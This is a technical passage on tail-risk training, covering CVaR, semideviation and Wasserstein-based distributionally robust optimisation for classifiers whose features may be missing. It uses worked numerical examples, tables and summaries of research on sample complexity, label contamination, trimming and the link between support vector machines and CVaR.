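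If the future missing rate is known, those fixed weights are more precise than CVaR. Suppose 5% of rows are incomplete, with a loss of 1.5 each, another 5% are complete but hard, with a loss of 2.0, and the remaining 90% have a loss of 0.1. If the incomplete rows rise to 50%, the average loss is 0.85. The CVaR at α = 0.1 is 1.75, because it also allows for the hard complete rows becoming ten times as common. Training on CVaR therefore partly guards against a shift that won't happen, but it doesn't require knowing in advance which group will grow.

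### When no training row has the gap

If every training row is complete, no α gives a guarantee unless blanking features produces rows that also occur naturally. Otherwise, the blanked rows have zero probability in training, and no finite weight can make that probability positive.

The guarantee sometimes covers missing features. For example, blanking a pixel at the edge of a digit image changes nothing if the pixel was already black. Now suppose a thermometer reads in whole degrees, the average reading is 18, and 8% of training rows have that reading. If mean imputation replaces every reading with 18, rows with an 18 become 12.5 times as common, so α must be at most 0.08 for the guarantee to apply. It must be even smaller if the rows that really had a reading of 18 differ from the rest in their labels or other features. If the thermometer read to several decimal places, hardly any training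 row would match the filled-in value exactly, and the guarantee would effectively no longer apply.

A classifier may still work without a guarantee. *Feature-Level Domain Adaptation* (2015) split six public datasets into complete rows for training and rows with gaps for testing, and filled the gaps with zeros. Unadjusted classifiers performed at chance level on the heart arrhythmia and car datasets. In the hepatitis and ozone datasets, the complete and incomplete rows seemed to differ little.

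The guarantee easily covers the opposite change, from incomplete training data to complete data in use, if enough training rows are complete. When 10% of the training rows have a gap, the complete rows need a weight of only 1.11. But if every training image is missing nine-tenths of its pixels, as could happen in an experiment like Dentcheva and Tian's, then clean images are outside the ambiguity set too, and the guarantee would not explain a good result on them.

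### What blanking does to a linear classifier

The losses on complete data may not indicate that a linear classifier will do badly when a feature is missing, as a case with two features shows. Let x be (1, 1) for every example with label +1 and (−1, −1) for every example with label −1, so that either feature alone separates the classes.

| Weights | Margin on complete data | Without feature 1 | Without feature 2 | Squared norm |
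|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3 | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| (1.5, 1.5) | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

If feature 1 is blank, the first classifier gives every example a score of zero and predicts +1 for all of them, while the second still classifies every example correctly. But on complete data both have a margin of 3 on every example, so their losses are identical, and they have the same risk under the mean, CVaR at any α and every other coherent measure.

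Only the penalty on large weights distinguishes them. The squared norm is 9 for the first and 4.5 for the second, so a penalty on it favors the second equally under ERM and CVaR. If an experiment uses different penalties for ERM and CVaR, an effect of the penalty could look like an effect of the risk measure.

Gaps in the training data have a similar effect. Zhou and colleagues show that in linear regression, randomly blanking values at rate m and scaling up the rest to compensate acts like a squared penalty on the weights, proportional to m/(1 − m). That factor is 0.11 when a tenth of the values are missing and 1 when half are. When values are removed throughout, this penalty already favors ERM solutions that spread their weights over several features.

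### When large losses point to the missing feature

Tail-risk training can help when some training examples naturally lack the strong feature. Those examples have large losses because they lack it, so emphasizing them shifts weight to the other features. The following example has three kinds of training data. The table gives the features for label +1, and those for label −1 have the opposite signs. Each weight must lie between −1 and 1, a constraint that replaces the norm penalty.

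| Kind of example | Share | Features | Margin after ERM | Margin after CVaR training, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both features agree | 75% | (1, 1) | 1 | 1.67 |
| Second feature misleads | 20% | (1, −0.5) | 1 | 0.67 |
| First feature is absent | 5% | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.67 |

ERM with hinge loss gives the weights (1, 0). Raising the second weight by 0.1 would cut the loss by 0.1 on the 5% of examples that lack the first feature but add 0.05 on the 20% that the second feature misleads, so the average loss would rise by 0.005. CVaR at α = 0.1 counts the examples that lack the first feature ten times as heavily as the average does, and is minimized at the weights (1, 0.67). These weights raise the average loss from 0.05 to 0.083 and lower the CVaR from 0.5 to 0.33. Order-one semideviation at κ = 1 also raises the second weight, but only to 0.11.

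Suppose the share of examples without the first feature rises from 5% to 50%. The average loss is then 0.5 for the ERM classifier and 0.20 for the CVaR classifier, which is below the guaranteed upper bound of 0.33. If the classes are equally common, the CVaR classifier makes no errors, while the ERM classifier gets a quarter of all examples wrong because it predicts +1 whenever the first feature is absent.

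Blanking the first feature on every example turns those that the second feature misleads into (0, −0.5), a kind of example that the training data doesn't contain. The CVaR classifier gets these examples wrong, which make up 20% of the total, and its average loss is 0.53, well above 0.33. The guarantee fails because the shift is outside the ambiguity set. The ERM classifier still does worse, with half its predictions wrong and an average loss of 1. Tail-risk training helps with this shift even though the theorem doesn't cover it, because the rare examples led the classifier to use the second feature.

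Whether training on tail losses helps with missing features depends on what makes those losses large. If they came mostly from examples with a misleading second feature, training on them would take weight away from that feature, and losing the first feature would then do more damage.

### Moving the inputs instead of reweighting them

*Unifying Distributionally Robust Optimization via Optimal Transport Theory* (Blanchet, Kuhn and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two ways to build an ambiguity set. One changes how likely each outcome is, as coherent risk measures do. The other changes the outcomes themselves, usually with a Wasserstein ball, which is the set of all distributions one can reach by moving the training examples by an average distance of at most a chosen radius. The paper combines the two, so that the worst case can alter both the frequencies and the values.

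A Wasserstein ball can contain distributions with blanked inputs even if every training row is complete. In the example with features (1, 1) and (−1, −1), blanking feature 1 moves a row a distance of 1. If half the rows lose feature 1, the average distance is 0.5, so a ball of radius 0.5 contains the resulting distribution.

Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani (2017), in *Regularization via Mass Transportation*, show what training against such a ball amounts to for linear models. If only the inputs can move and the labels are fixed, familiar penalties on the weights emerge as special cases. For hinge loss with unrestricted inputs, the worst-case average is the ordinary average plus the radius times a norm of the weights. The way of measuring distance determines which norm:

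| Distance between two inputs | Norm of the weights | (3, 0) | (1.5, 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the changes in all features | Largest weight | 3 | 1.5 |
| Straight-line distance | Square root of the sum of squares | 3 | 2.12 |
| Largest change in any one feature | Sum of the weights' sizes | 3 | 3 |

The first distance separates the two classifiers most clearly, since an adversary who may change the inputs by a total of 1 does the most damage by changing only the feature with the largest weight. The last distance doesn't separate them at all, because it counts changing both features by 1 as no larger than changing one of them by 1. Wasserstein training therefore favors spread-out weights only if the distance suits the kind of gap that is likely.

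These guarantees are also loose. With the first distance and a radius of 0.5, the worst-case average is 1.5 for the weights (3, 0) and 0.75 for (1.5, 1.5). If half the examples lose feature 1, the averages are 0.5 and 0. Covering an image that loses most of its pixels would require a large radius, and the ball would then probably include changes that turn one digit into another. Training against the worst deletion of a limited number of features avoids this by allowing only deletions.

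Li, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Transfer Learning with Structurally Missing Covariates*, object to standard ambiguity sets for a related reason. They consider these sets, which vary the joint distribution of all the variables, too conservative and badly targeted when the uncertainty is about the missing ones. Their method predicts from the features that will be available. In training, it guards against the worst way the missing features might depend on the available ones, within a fixed distance of the pattern in the training data.

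Li and colleagues trained their model on 9,755 American patients who had a cardiac arrest outside hospital, to predict which patients would leave hospital in good neurological condition. The American data included ambulance response time, epinephrine dose and blood acidity, which were missing from the registries in Singapore, Japan and Korea where they tested the model. In each country, its calibration error, the gap between predicted and observed frequencies, was at least 45% lower than the best alternative's. The method assumes that patients with the same values on all features, including the missing ones, have the same chance of recovery everywhere, which nobody can check where the features are missing.

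### Rare shifts in CVaR anchor regression

In *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts*, Londschien (2026) proves more exactly which shifts a CVaR term covers. The paper deals with regression, which predicts a quantity, and only outlines an extension to classification. The data come from many environments, such as hospitals or city districts, a few of which differ strongly from the rest.

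In each environment, the mean squared error is the square of the mean error plus the variance of the errors. Ordinary anchor regression adds the variance, averaged over environments, to γ times the squared mean error, also averaged over environments. This protects against shifts inside an ellipsoid whose shape depends on the average size of the training shifts in each direction. Londschien replaces the second average with the CVaR over environments.

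In one example, 90% of the training data come from environments where the first input has shifted by 1 in either direction, and 10% from environments where the second input has shifted by 3. The mean squared shift is 0.9 for both inputs (0.9 × 1² = 0.1 × 3²). To cover a shift of 3, which is 9 when squared, ordinary anchor regression needs γ to be at least 10. A γ this large also protects against shifts of 3 in the first input, which never occurred, and reduces accuracy in the common environments. The CVaR version at α = 0.1 can put all its weight on the rare environments, where the mean squared shift is 9, so γ = 1 is enough.

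When α is no larger than the share of the rarest environment, the set consists of all the training shifts, their mirror images and every mixture of these, multiplied by the square root of γ. With γ above 1, the method covers shifts larger than any in the training data, which reweighting alone could not do. This relies on assuming a linear model in which a shift adds a constant to the inputs. The method can therefore cover a sensor that reads several units too high, if some training environments had a similar fault, but not a sensor that goes blank, because going blank also removes the natural variation in the readings, which the model assumes is unchanged.

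Londschien also shows that applying CVaR to the total loss of each environment gives extra weight to environments that are merely noisy, which in one example made it worse than ordinary anchor regression. Missing features raise a similar problem because if a row has lost the information needed to predict its label, its loss stays high whatever weights the classifier uses.

Londschien trained models to predict New York taxi fares on 6 million trips from July 2019 and tested them on trips from April 2020, during the pandemic. For linear models, boosted trees and neural networks, lowering α and γ together reduced the average error in the worst tenth of pickup zones and left the overall average error about the same. But lowering α also increases the variance of the estimates. In a simple Gaussian example, the variance of the estimated weight rose sharply as α fell from 1 to 0.1 with γ fixed.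 If the shifts form an ellipsoid, ordinary anchor regression with a suitable γ gives the same protection with less variance.

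## When tail-risk training gains nothing or does harm

Even if a shift lies inside the ambiguity set, tail-risk training may choose the same classifier as ERM or a worse one. The simplest case is the 0/1 loss, which counts errors.

### Counting errors

Suppose a classifier gets a share p of the training examples wrong, so its 0/1 loss is 1 on those examples and 0 on the rest. If p is at most α, the worst αn losses include all pn errors, and their average is pn/(αn) = p/α. If p is larger than α, the worst αn losses are all 1. Therefore

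CVaR = min(1, p/α)

At α = 0.1, an error rate of 3% gives a CVaR of 0.3 for the zero-one loss, and an error rate of 2% gives 0.2. CVaR never falls as the error rate rises, so the classifier with the fewest errors also has the lowest CVaR. *Boosted CVaR Classification* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) proves this for deterministic classifiers, which always give the same prediction for the same input. Weihua Hu and colleagues showed the same in 2018 for ambiguity sets that limit how far the example weights may diverge from equal weights.

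If the best available classifier has an error rate below α, the same classifiers minimise both the error rate and the CVaR of the zero-one loss. Otherwise every classifier has a CVaR of 1. At α = 0.1, for example, a classifier that is wrong on 15% of examples would have the same CVaR as one that is wrong on 40%, so minimising CVaR could return either. This can happen when most features are missing throughout the data, because even the best classifier may then get more than a tenth of the examples wrong.

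The same ranking holds for any coherent measure that depends only on the sizes of the losses, not on which examples they belong to. Given two classifiers, we can rearrange the losses of the one with fewer errors so that all its errors fall on examples the other also gets wrong. This doesn't change its risk, and its loss on each example is now no larger than the other's, so by monotonicity its risk is no higher. *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control* (Holland, 2024) proves similar results for value-at-risk and exponential tilting, which are not coherent.

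Two classifiers with the same error rate can differ greatly in robustness to missing features. Suppose 5% of rows are incomplete, and classifiers E and F each get 3% of all rows wrong. E's errors are all on incomplete rows and F's are all on complete ones. If the incomplete rows rise to 50%, E's error rate becomes 30% and F's becomes 1.6%. Yet both have a CVaR of 0.3 at α = 0.1, because CVaR takes the worst reweighting for each classifier separately. Holland describes a remedy from Hu and colleagues that lets only the shares of a few groups vary. If the groups were complete and incomplete rows, this criterion would favor F.

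The collapse is consistent with the earlier example, in which the CVaR classifier made no errors after the shift and the ERM classifier got a quarter of the examples wrong, because both classifiers minimised the hinge loss rather than the number of errors. Minimising training errors would also have ruled out the ERM classifier, since it got 2.5% of the training examples wrong and the CVaR classifier got none wrong.

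What does change under the 0/1 loss is the amount of data needed. Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences*, study ambiguity sets that limit how unequal the weights may be. In the best-known case, the average squared difference between the weights and 1 may be at most 2R, where R is the radius of the set. A classifier with error rate p then has a worst-case error rate of

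p + √(2R·p(1 − p))

until this reaches 1, at p = 1/(1 + 2R). With R = 0.5, an ordinary error rate of 3% becomes 20%, and 1% becomes 11%. The order of the classifiers stays the same, so ERM still finds the best one.

Because of the square root, a low worst-case error rate requires a much lower ordinary error rate. To bring the worst-case error rate down to 10%, the ordinary error rate must be about 0.85%, and to bring it down to 1%, about 0.01%. Aigner-Horev and colleagues prove that if some available classifier makes no errors, the number of examples needed for a worst-case error rate of ε grows as 1/ε², compared with 1/ε for the ordinary error rate. If no classifier is perfect, it grows as 1/ε² in both cases. ERM achieves these rates up to logarithmic factors. A CVaR of ε requires an error rate of αε, so if a perfect classifier exists, it takes about 1/α times as many examples as an ordinary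 error rate of ε. In this setting, someone who wants protection against reweighting can keep the ERM objective but needs more data.

### Choosing a model at random

Zhai and colleagues avoid the collapse with randomised classifiers, which draw one of several models at random for each prediction. The loss on an example is then the probability of an error, which can be anywhere between 0 and 1. In one case they describe, five models have an average error rate of 10%, and at least four of the five get each example right. A single model with 10% errors has a CVaR of 1 at α = 0.1. Drawing one of the five at random gives the same average error rate but a CVaR of only 0.2, because no example has an error probability above 20%. They also prove that a randomised classifier never has a higher CVaR than a deterministic one with the same average error.

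Random choice is not the best use of these five models, though. A majority vote is deterministic and would get every example right.

Zhai and colleagues recommend an algorithm that trains models one after another. An example's weight grows exponentially with the number of earlier models that got it wrong. A linear program then minimises the CVaR on validation data by adjusting the probability of drawing each model. They tested the algorithm on COMPAS, a table of data on criminal defendants used to predict reoffending, and on CelebA, where the task was to recognise blond hair in photographs. They also tested it on the image collections CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Each classifier combined 50 or 100 models.

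On the test data, Zhai and colleagues' method, which draws at random among many models, had a much lower CVaR than ERM at small α, but lower accuracy on the majority of examples. At large α, its CVaR was about the same as ERM's, and nearly all the probability went to the first model, which was trained with ERM. Zhai and colleagues compared their method with a single ERM network, so the results don't separate the effect of reweighting from the effect of drawing among many models. They also tested only on complete inputs. In practice, someone whose credit application fails could keep applying until the method drew a more favorable model.

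### Surrogate losses

In practice both ERM and tail-risk training minimise a surrogate loss, so the 0/1 result doesn't establish which makes fewer errors. Holland shows that the answer depends largely on how flexible the classifier is. If it can represent any function of the features, minimising the exponentially tilted hinge loss or cross-entropy also minimises the error rate, as minimising the average does. The proof requires a criterion that changes whenever any loss changes, however small that loss is. CVaR is unaffected by changes in losses that stay below its threshold, so a classifier can have the lowest possible CVaR without having the lowest error rate.

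With a restricted classifier, the criteria can lead to opposite choices. Holland gives an example with two classifiers that always make opposite predictions. Suppose 90% of examples lie near the origin, and the other 10% lie twice as far out with labels that contradict the pattern. The first classifier has a margin of 2 on the near examples and −4 on the far ones, while the second has margins of −2 and 4.

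| Criterion | First classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 10% | 90% |
| Average cross-entropy | 0.52 | 1.92 |
| CVaR of cross-entropy, α = 0.2 | 2.07 | 2.13 |
| CVaR of cross-entropy, α = 0.1 | 4.02 | 2.13 |

For α below about 0.19, CVaR prefers the classifier that gets nine out of ten examples wrong.

If training can also rescale the scores, the CVaR at α = 0.1 is lowest when every score is zero, which gives a cross-entropy of 0.69 on every example. Any other scale raises the loss above 0.69 on either the near or the far examples. This classifier predicts +1 for everything, so it gets 45% of examples wrong if the near examples are evenly split between the classes. Training with ERM would keep the first classifier's predictions and its 10% error rate.

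### Networks that fit every training example

As a classifier fits the training data better, the hinge loss starts to behave like the 0/1 loss. Once no more than a share α of the examples have a loss above zero, CVaR is simply the average loss divided by α. If λ is the strength of the penalty on squared weights, minimising

CVaR + λ‖w‖²

is then the same as minimising the average loss plus αλ‖w‖². For a linear classifier this equivalence is exact if, at the solution, at most a share α of the examples have margins of 1 or less. At α = 0.1, the CVaR classifier is then an ERM classifier with a tenth of the penalty. An experiment that used the same λ for both methods would really be comparing two penalties, and tuning λ for ERM would remove the difference.

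A large neural network can go further and fit every training example almost perfectly. A coherent measure is a maximum of weighted averages, so it can't exceed the largest loss. If every training loss is below 0.01, the mean, the semideviation measures and CVaR at every α all lie between 0 and 0.01. Zhai and colleagues credit Shiori Sagawa and colleagues with this observation about highly flexible classifiers. Two such networks may differ greatly on new examples even though their training objectives are nearly equal.

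Performance on new examples then depends mostly on regularisation, such as a weight penalty, and on early stopping, which ends training before the fit is complete. Both leave some training losses well above zero, so the risk measure can still influence which losses stay high.

Cross-entropy never quite reaches zero, but late in training ERM also concentrates on the hardest examples. The slope of the loss at margin m has magnitude 1/(1 + e^m), so it is about 147 times as large at a margin of 5 as at a margin of 10. When the fit is nearly perfect, ERM therefore already does part of what CVaR training is meant to do.

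Holland trained neural networks on four image collections with several criteria, including CVaR and exponential tilting. Each criterion had ten possible settings, and Holland selected the one with the best validation accuracy. All the methods could reach near-perfect training accuracy, and their test accuracy was essentially the same. For exponential tilting, the selected setting was plain ERM in every trial. For CVaR, α could be as low as 0.1, but the selected values were much higher:

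| Dataset | Average selected α for CVaR |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.86 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.72 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 0.54 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.80 |

The test images came from the usual test sets, so tail-risk training might still have helped under distribution shift. But an engineer who tunes α for accuracy on ordinary validation data may well end up close to ERM.

### How few examples the tail contains

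CVaR training also uses fewer examples at a time. With 75 training examples and α = 0.1, the tail holds 7.5 examples, so the seven with the largest losses get full weight and the next one gets half. The other 67 get no weight and only help determine which examples are in the tail.

In *The Privacy Price of Tail-Risk Learning*, Mansouri (2026) calls αn the effective tail sample size. If losses lie between 0 and a fixed maximum, the error in estimating CVaR shrinks in proportion to 1/√(αn), compared with 1/√n for the average loss. At α = 0.1, it therefore takes roughly 750 examples to estimate CVaR as precisely as one can estimate the average from 75.

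No method can avoid this need for more data in general. Suppose all but a share α of examples have zero loss under every classifier. The CVaR is then the average loss over the remaining examples, and a sample of n contains only about αn of them. Mansouri uses a construction of this kind to show that ordinary learning from about αn examples is a special case of CVaR learning.

Tail-risk training also gives a single record more influence. If B is the maximum loss and n is the number of examples, changing one record can move the average loss by at most B/n, but the CVaR by up to B/(αn). With 75 examples and α = 0.1, these limits are 1.3% and 13% of B. Mansouri focuses mainly on differential privacy, which requires that changing one person's record should barely affect the probabilities of a training method's possible outputs. A private method has to hide the larger influence with random noise.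 This adds an error proportional to 1/(εαn), where a smaller ε means stricter privacy.

Mansouri's result implies a tenfold increase in data when α falls from 1 to 0.1, whereas the bound in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* implies a hundredfold increase. They differ because Mansouri assumes a maximum loss, while the other paper assumes only that the average squared loss is bounded, which allows a few very large losses in the tail. Image classifiers can meet Mansouri's assumption because pixel values have fixed limits, so limiting the weights also limits the hinge loss and cross-entropy. A table with occasional extreme values may be closer to the other paper's assumption.

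Training needs still more data if the squared losses have no finite average. If the losses raised to some lower power q, between 1 and 2, do have a finite average, the error shrinks as n^−(1−1/q), apart from logarithmic factors. Halving the error takes four times as many examples at q = 2 and eight times as many at q = 1.5.

Under such heavy tails, the choice of classifier can depend on one example. The paper constructs a case in which one of two classifiers has a strictly lower CVaR over the whole population, yet for some training samples, changing a single example can reverse the choice. The probability of drawing such a sample falls no faster than about n^(1−q). At q = 1.5, a hundred times as many examples might reduce it only tenfold. This is a worst case built for the proof, but it rules out a general guarantee of stability.

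A small change in the data can also move the threshold a long way if few losses lie near it. Classifier A has no losses between 0.1 and 1.0, so its value-at-risk is 0.1 at α = 0.2 but 1.0 at α = 0.19.

One remedy in the same paper is a truncated estimator, which caps every loss at (Mn)^(1/q), where M is an assumed bound on the average of the losses raised to the power q. The cap preserves the best possible rate, but it is loose. It can change a loss only when the sample's own average of those powers exceeds M, because a single term can't be larger than the sum of all of them. Classifier A has an average squared loss of 1.008, which at q = 2 gives a cap of 3.17, above its largest loss of 3.0. This truncation limits freak values but would leave many mislabeled examples untouched.

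### Wrong labels in the tail

A mislabeled example tends to have a large loss because the classifier predicts the correct label instead of the given one. If the correct label would give a margin of 2, the wrong label gives a margin of −2, and the hinge loss rises from 0 to 3. The better the classifier has learned the true pattern, the more of its tail losses come from wrong labels. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, any method that aims at tail performance can be very sensitive to outliers.

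To see how much label contamination each risk measure can withstand, suppose a single feature always equals the true label, +1 or −1, but some training labels are wrong. A classifier with weight w between 0 and 1 has a hinge loss of 1 − w on correctly labeled examples and 1 + w on mislabeled ones. Raising w lowers the first loss and raises the second by the same amount, so it reduces the weighted loss only if the risk measure gives correctly labeled examples more than half of the total weight.

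Under ERM, the classifier uses a perfect predictor as long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong. Under CVaR, correctly labelled rows must make up most of the tail, so the share of wrong labels has to be below α/2. Above that limit, the best weight on the predictor is 0, and the classifier ignores it. The next table compares these limits with the largest shift that each measure covers if 5% of training rows are incomplete.

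| Measure | Limit on wrong labels | Incomplete rows can rise from 5% to |
|---|---|---|
| Mean (ERM) | 50% | 5% |
| Semideviation, p = 1, κ = 1 | 29% | 9.75% |
| CVaR, α = 0.5 | 25% | 10% |
| Semideviation, p = 2, κ = 1 | 16% | 26% |
| CVaR, α = 0.2 | 10% | 25% |
| CVaR, α = 0.1 | 5% | 50% |

The results in both columns depend on how much extra weight a measure can give to a small group of rows. Extra weight helps if those rows are missing a feature, because such rows may become common once the classifier is in use, but it can stop the classifier from learning if the rows are mislabeled. Robustness to shifts therefore conflicts with robustness to contamination, and we can't tell from the size of a loss whether it came from a missing feature or a wrong label. The conflict is more severe for some measures than others, since order-two semideviation does slightly better than CVaR at α = 0.2 in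 both columns.

Correctly labeled rows can also fill the tail if they have lost all their features. Suppose blanking has set every feature to zero in a tenth of the training rows, and the classifier has no constant term. Those rows always have a score of 0 and a hinge loss of 1. At α = 0.1, the CVaR is then exactly 1 for every classifier that gets the other rows right, whether their margins are 0.01 or 2. The average loss, which ERM minimizes, is still lower with the larger margins.

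*On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* proposes a second estimator for contaminated data. It divides the examples into blocks, caps the losses and takes the median of the block results, so a few corrupted blocks can't determine the outcome. If the average squared loss is bounded, contaminating a share c of the data still adds an error proportional to √c/α. At α = 0.1, this is ten times the corresponding error for the average loss. The method is also impractical for classifiers with many weights, because it requires comparisons over a fine grid of candidate solutions.

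### Leaving out the largest losses

A more direct approach is to exclude the highest losses. Interval CVaR does this by averaging only the losses between two quantiles. For example, it could drop the worst 5% and average the next 5%. In the example with one feature and 5% wrong labels, this cutoff removes all the mislabeled examples, and training raises w to 1. Zhai and colleagues point to a related algorithm, DORO, which ignores some of the highest losses in each batch of training examples.

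You and Liu (2026), in *Quantification of Tail-trimming Effects for Interval CVaR Based Nonlinear Regression*, study when an estimate stays close to the truth if the data distribution changes slightly, where a slight change can include moving a small share of the data arbitrarily far. Under some conditions on the model and the loss, they prove that the estimate is stable in this sense if and only if the method trims the largest losses. Neither ERM nor CVaR does so, and both are therefore unstable. CVaR ignores the smallest losses, but this does not affect stability. Without trimming, even a tiny share of the data can dominate the fit if it lies far enough away. The theorem covers regression, but the same mechanism applies to classification with surrogate losses that grow without limit.

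Trimming the largest losses can make the training objective non-convex. With ten examples, dropping the worst tenth and averaging the next tenth leaves only the second-largest loss, which is the value-at-risk at α = 0.1. Training can therefore get stuck in a local minimum, like those at classifiers C and D.

Trimming also requires a guess at how much of the data is bad. If 5% of the examples are mislabeled and the method drops only the worst 2%, the other 3% become the highest-loss examples in the new tail. If all the labels are correct, trimming discards valid examples.

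For missing features, the most serious drawback of trimming the largest losses is that it removes protection against shifts. In the earlier example with three kinds of training data, 5% of examples lacked the first feature, and training with CVaR at α = 0.1 raised the second weight to 0.67. Now suppose the method drops the worst 5% of losses and averages the next 5%. With weights (1, 0), only the examples without the first feature have a positive loss, and trimming removes exactly those. The score is 0, the lowest possible, so training returns the same weights as ERM, and the classifier does no better than ERM's if such examples become common.

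## Support vector machines built on coherent risk

A support vector machine is ERM with hinge loss and a penalty on squared weights, so its training problem stays convex when a coherent risk measure replaces the average loss. One long-established version already minimises a CVaR, although its inventors did not describe it that way.

### The ν-support vector machine

The ordinary, "soft-margin" machine requires a margin of 1. In 2000, Bernhard Schölkopf and colleagues proposed a version in which training chooses the required margin r as well. It minimises

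½‖w‖² − νr + (1/n) · [(r − m₁)+ + … + (r − mₙ)+]

over the weights w, the classifier's constant term and r. The setting ν lies between 0 and 1. The term −νr rewards a large required margin, and the last term charges the examples that fall short of it.

Now write η for −r. The last two terms become

ν · { η + (1/(νn)) · [(−m₁ − η)+ + … + (−mₙ − η)+] }

The expression in braces is Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula for CVaR, with the negative margin as the loss and ν as the tail fraction. Minimising over η turns the whole objective into

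½‖w‖² + ν · CVaR(−m)

Akiko Takeda and Masashi Sugiyama published this equivalence in 2008. The original version also requires r to be at least zero, but this constraint has no effect because a negative r is never optimal. A negative r would make −νr positive and every other term at least zero, so the objective would be positive, whereas setting r and all weights to zero gives an objective of 0.

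For classifier A at ν = 0.2, the two smallest margins are −2 and 0, so the CVaR of the negative margin is 1. For classifier B, the CVaR is −0.52. If both classifiers have the same squared norm, B's objective is lower by 0.2 × 1.52, or about 0.30.

Doubling all the weights and the constant term doubles the CVaR but quadruples the penalty, so every direction of the weights has a best scale. At that scale, training maximises the average distance from the boundary among the worst ν share of examples, counting distances on the wrong side as negative. If no direction makes that average positive, the best weights are zero and the classifier is useless.

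At the best threshold r, at most a share ν of the training examples have margins below r. No example's worst-case weight can exceed 1/ν, so at least a share ν of the examples must have positive weight. The examples with positive weight are the support vectors, which determine the boundary.

### CVaR and the size of the penalty

The ordinary machine can produce the same boundaries as the ν-machine. If the ν-machine ends with r = 0.5, dividing its weights and constant term by 0.5 changes no prediction and makes the required margin 1. The rescaled weights minimise the average hinge loss plus (r/2)‖w‖², or 0.25‖w‖² here. The same training counts as ERM if the loss is defined as the hinge loss, and as tail-risk training if it is defined as the negative margin.

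The same rescaling works if one applies CVaR to the hinge loss itself. Hinge losses are never negative, so the best threshold η is at least zero, and a hinge loss exceeds η by (1 − η − m)+, which is another hinge loss with a required margin of 1 − η. Dividing the weights and constant term by 1 − η gives an ordinary support vector machine with penalty αλ(1 − η), where λ is the penalty in the CVaR problem. This penalty equals the αλ found earlier when η = 0, and is a twentieth of λ when α = 0.1 and η = 0.5. If η reaches 1, the weights are zero.

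For a linear classifier with a squared-norm penalty, then, ERM with another penalty can produce any useful boundary that minimizing CVaR of the pooled hinge losses produces. The two classifiers' scores differ only by a positive factor, so they make the same predictions on every input, including inputs with blanked features.

The earlier example with three kinds of training data follows the same pattern. With each weight limited to between −1 and 1, ERM gave the weights (1, 0) and CVaR at α = 0.1 gave (1, 0.67), which performed better when the first feature was missing. With limits of −1.5 and 1.5, ERM gives (1.5, 1), which is the CVaR classifier multiplied by 1.5, so it makes the same predictions.

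The argument depends on the loss having a single bend, at the required margin. A mixture of the average and CVaR has two bends, one at a margin of 1 and one where the loss passes the threshold. Order-one semideviation also has two, because it gives losses above the average more weight than losses between zero and the average. Rescaling cannot remove the second bend, so these measures can produce boundaries that ERM would not produce at any penalty.

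### A separate risk measure for each class

Jun-ya Gotoh and Stan Uryasev built support vector machines from a single risk measure over all training errors. Vitt, Dentcheva and Xiong (2018), in *Risk-Averse Classification*, object that a single measure cannot treat errors in one class more cautiously than errors in the other. Their example is a missed hurricane, which can cost far more than a false alarm. They give each class its own measure and minimise

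c · ρ₁(Z₁) + (1 − c) · ρ₂(Z₂) + λ‖w‖²

where Z₁ and Z₂ are the hinge losses in the two classes and c sets the balance between them.

Suppose 10 of 100 patients are ill, c is 0.5, and the designer uses the average loss for the healthy patients and CVaR at α = 0.2 for the ill ones. Each healthy patient then has 0.56% of the total weight. The two ill patients with the largest losses have 25% each, and the other eight have none. CVaR at α = 0.2 over all 100 patients would instead give 5% to each of the 20 largest losses, which might all belong to healthy patients.

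Vitt and colleagues prove that the resulting classifier also minimises a weighted average of the errors, with the weights held fixed. Each example's weight is its class's share (c or 1 − c) times its worst-case weight within the class, divided by the class size. As with any coherent measure, these weights depend on the final classifier's losses. For linear classifiers, varying c finds every Pareto-optimal classifier, meaning every one whose risk in one class cannot fall without rising in the other.

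Using a separate risk measure for each class can also fit a shift in missing features more closely. In an earlier example, one patient in ten was ill and 5% of patients lacked a test result at random, but in use only ill patients lacked it. A single CVaR needed α = 0.1 for everybody. With separate measures and class shares of 0.1 and 0.9, only the ill class needs α = 0.1. Among healthy patients, the share of complete rows rises only from 95% to 100%, so α = 0.95 is enough. The drawback is that the ill class's tail is very small and would contain only ten patients in a sample of 1,000.

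Vitt and colleagues tested several combinations on three public datasets, all with complete features. They compared them by F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases found). One combination had the highest F1 on all three datasets. It applied mean–upper-semideviation to the more common class and a mixture of the average and CVaR to the rarer one. Each cell below gives the result for the ordinary support vector machine first, then the result for this combination.

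| Dataset | F1 | Missed cases | False alarms | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast tumours | 0.916, 0.953 | 15, 9 | 21, 11 | 0.979, 0.985 |
| Diabetes | 0.668, 0.688 | 80, 62 | 107, 125 | 0.830, 0.830 |
| Seismic hazards | 0.284, 0.344 | 64, 87 | 471, 230 | 0.762, 0.755 |

Both kinds of error became rarer only on the tumour data. On the diabetes data, the total number of errors stayed at 187, with fewer missed cases and more false alarms. On the seismic data, F1 rose because the classifier raised half as many false alarms, but it missed more hazards.

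AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so it doesn't depend on the classifier's threshold. AUC hardly changed on the diabetes and seismic data, so moving the ordinary classifier's threshold might have produced much of the improvement in F1 on these two datasets.

There is a mathematical reason to suspect this. Suppose both classes use pure CVaR, and the thresholds require a score of at least 0.8 for one class and at most −0.4 for the other. Subtracting 0.2 from every score changes the requirements to 0.6 and −0.6, and dividing by 0.6 changes them to 1 and −1. The result is an ordinary support vector machine with different class weights, a different penalty and a shifted threshold. The best-performing combination is not pure CVaR, so the equivalence doesn't apply to it exactly. But its selected tail fractions were mild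 (0.75, 0.56 and 0.84), and the ordinary machine in the comparison had no class weight to tune.

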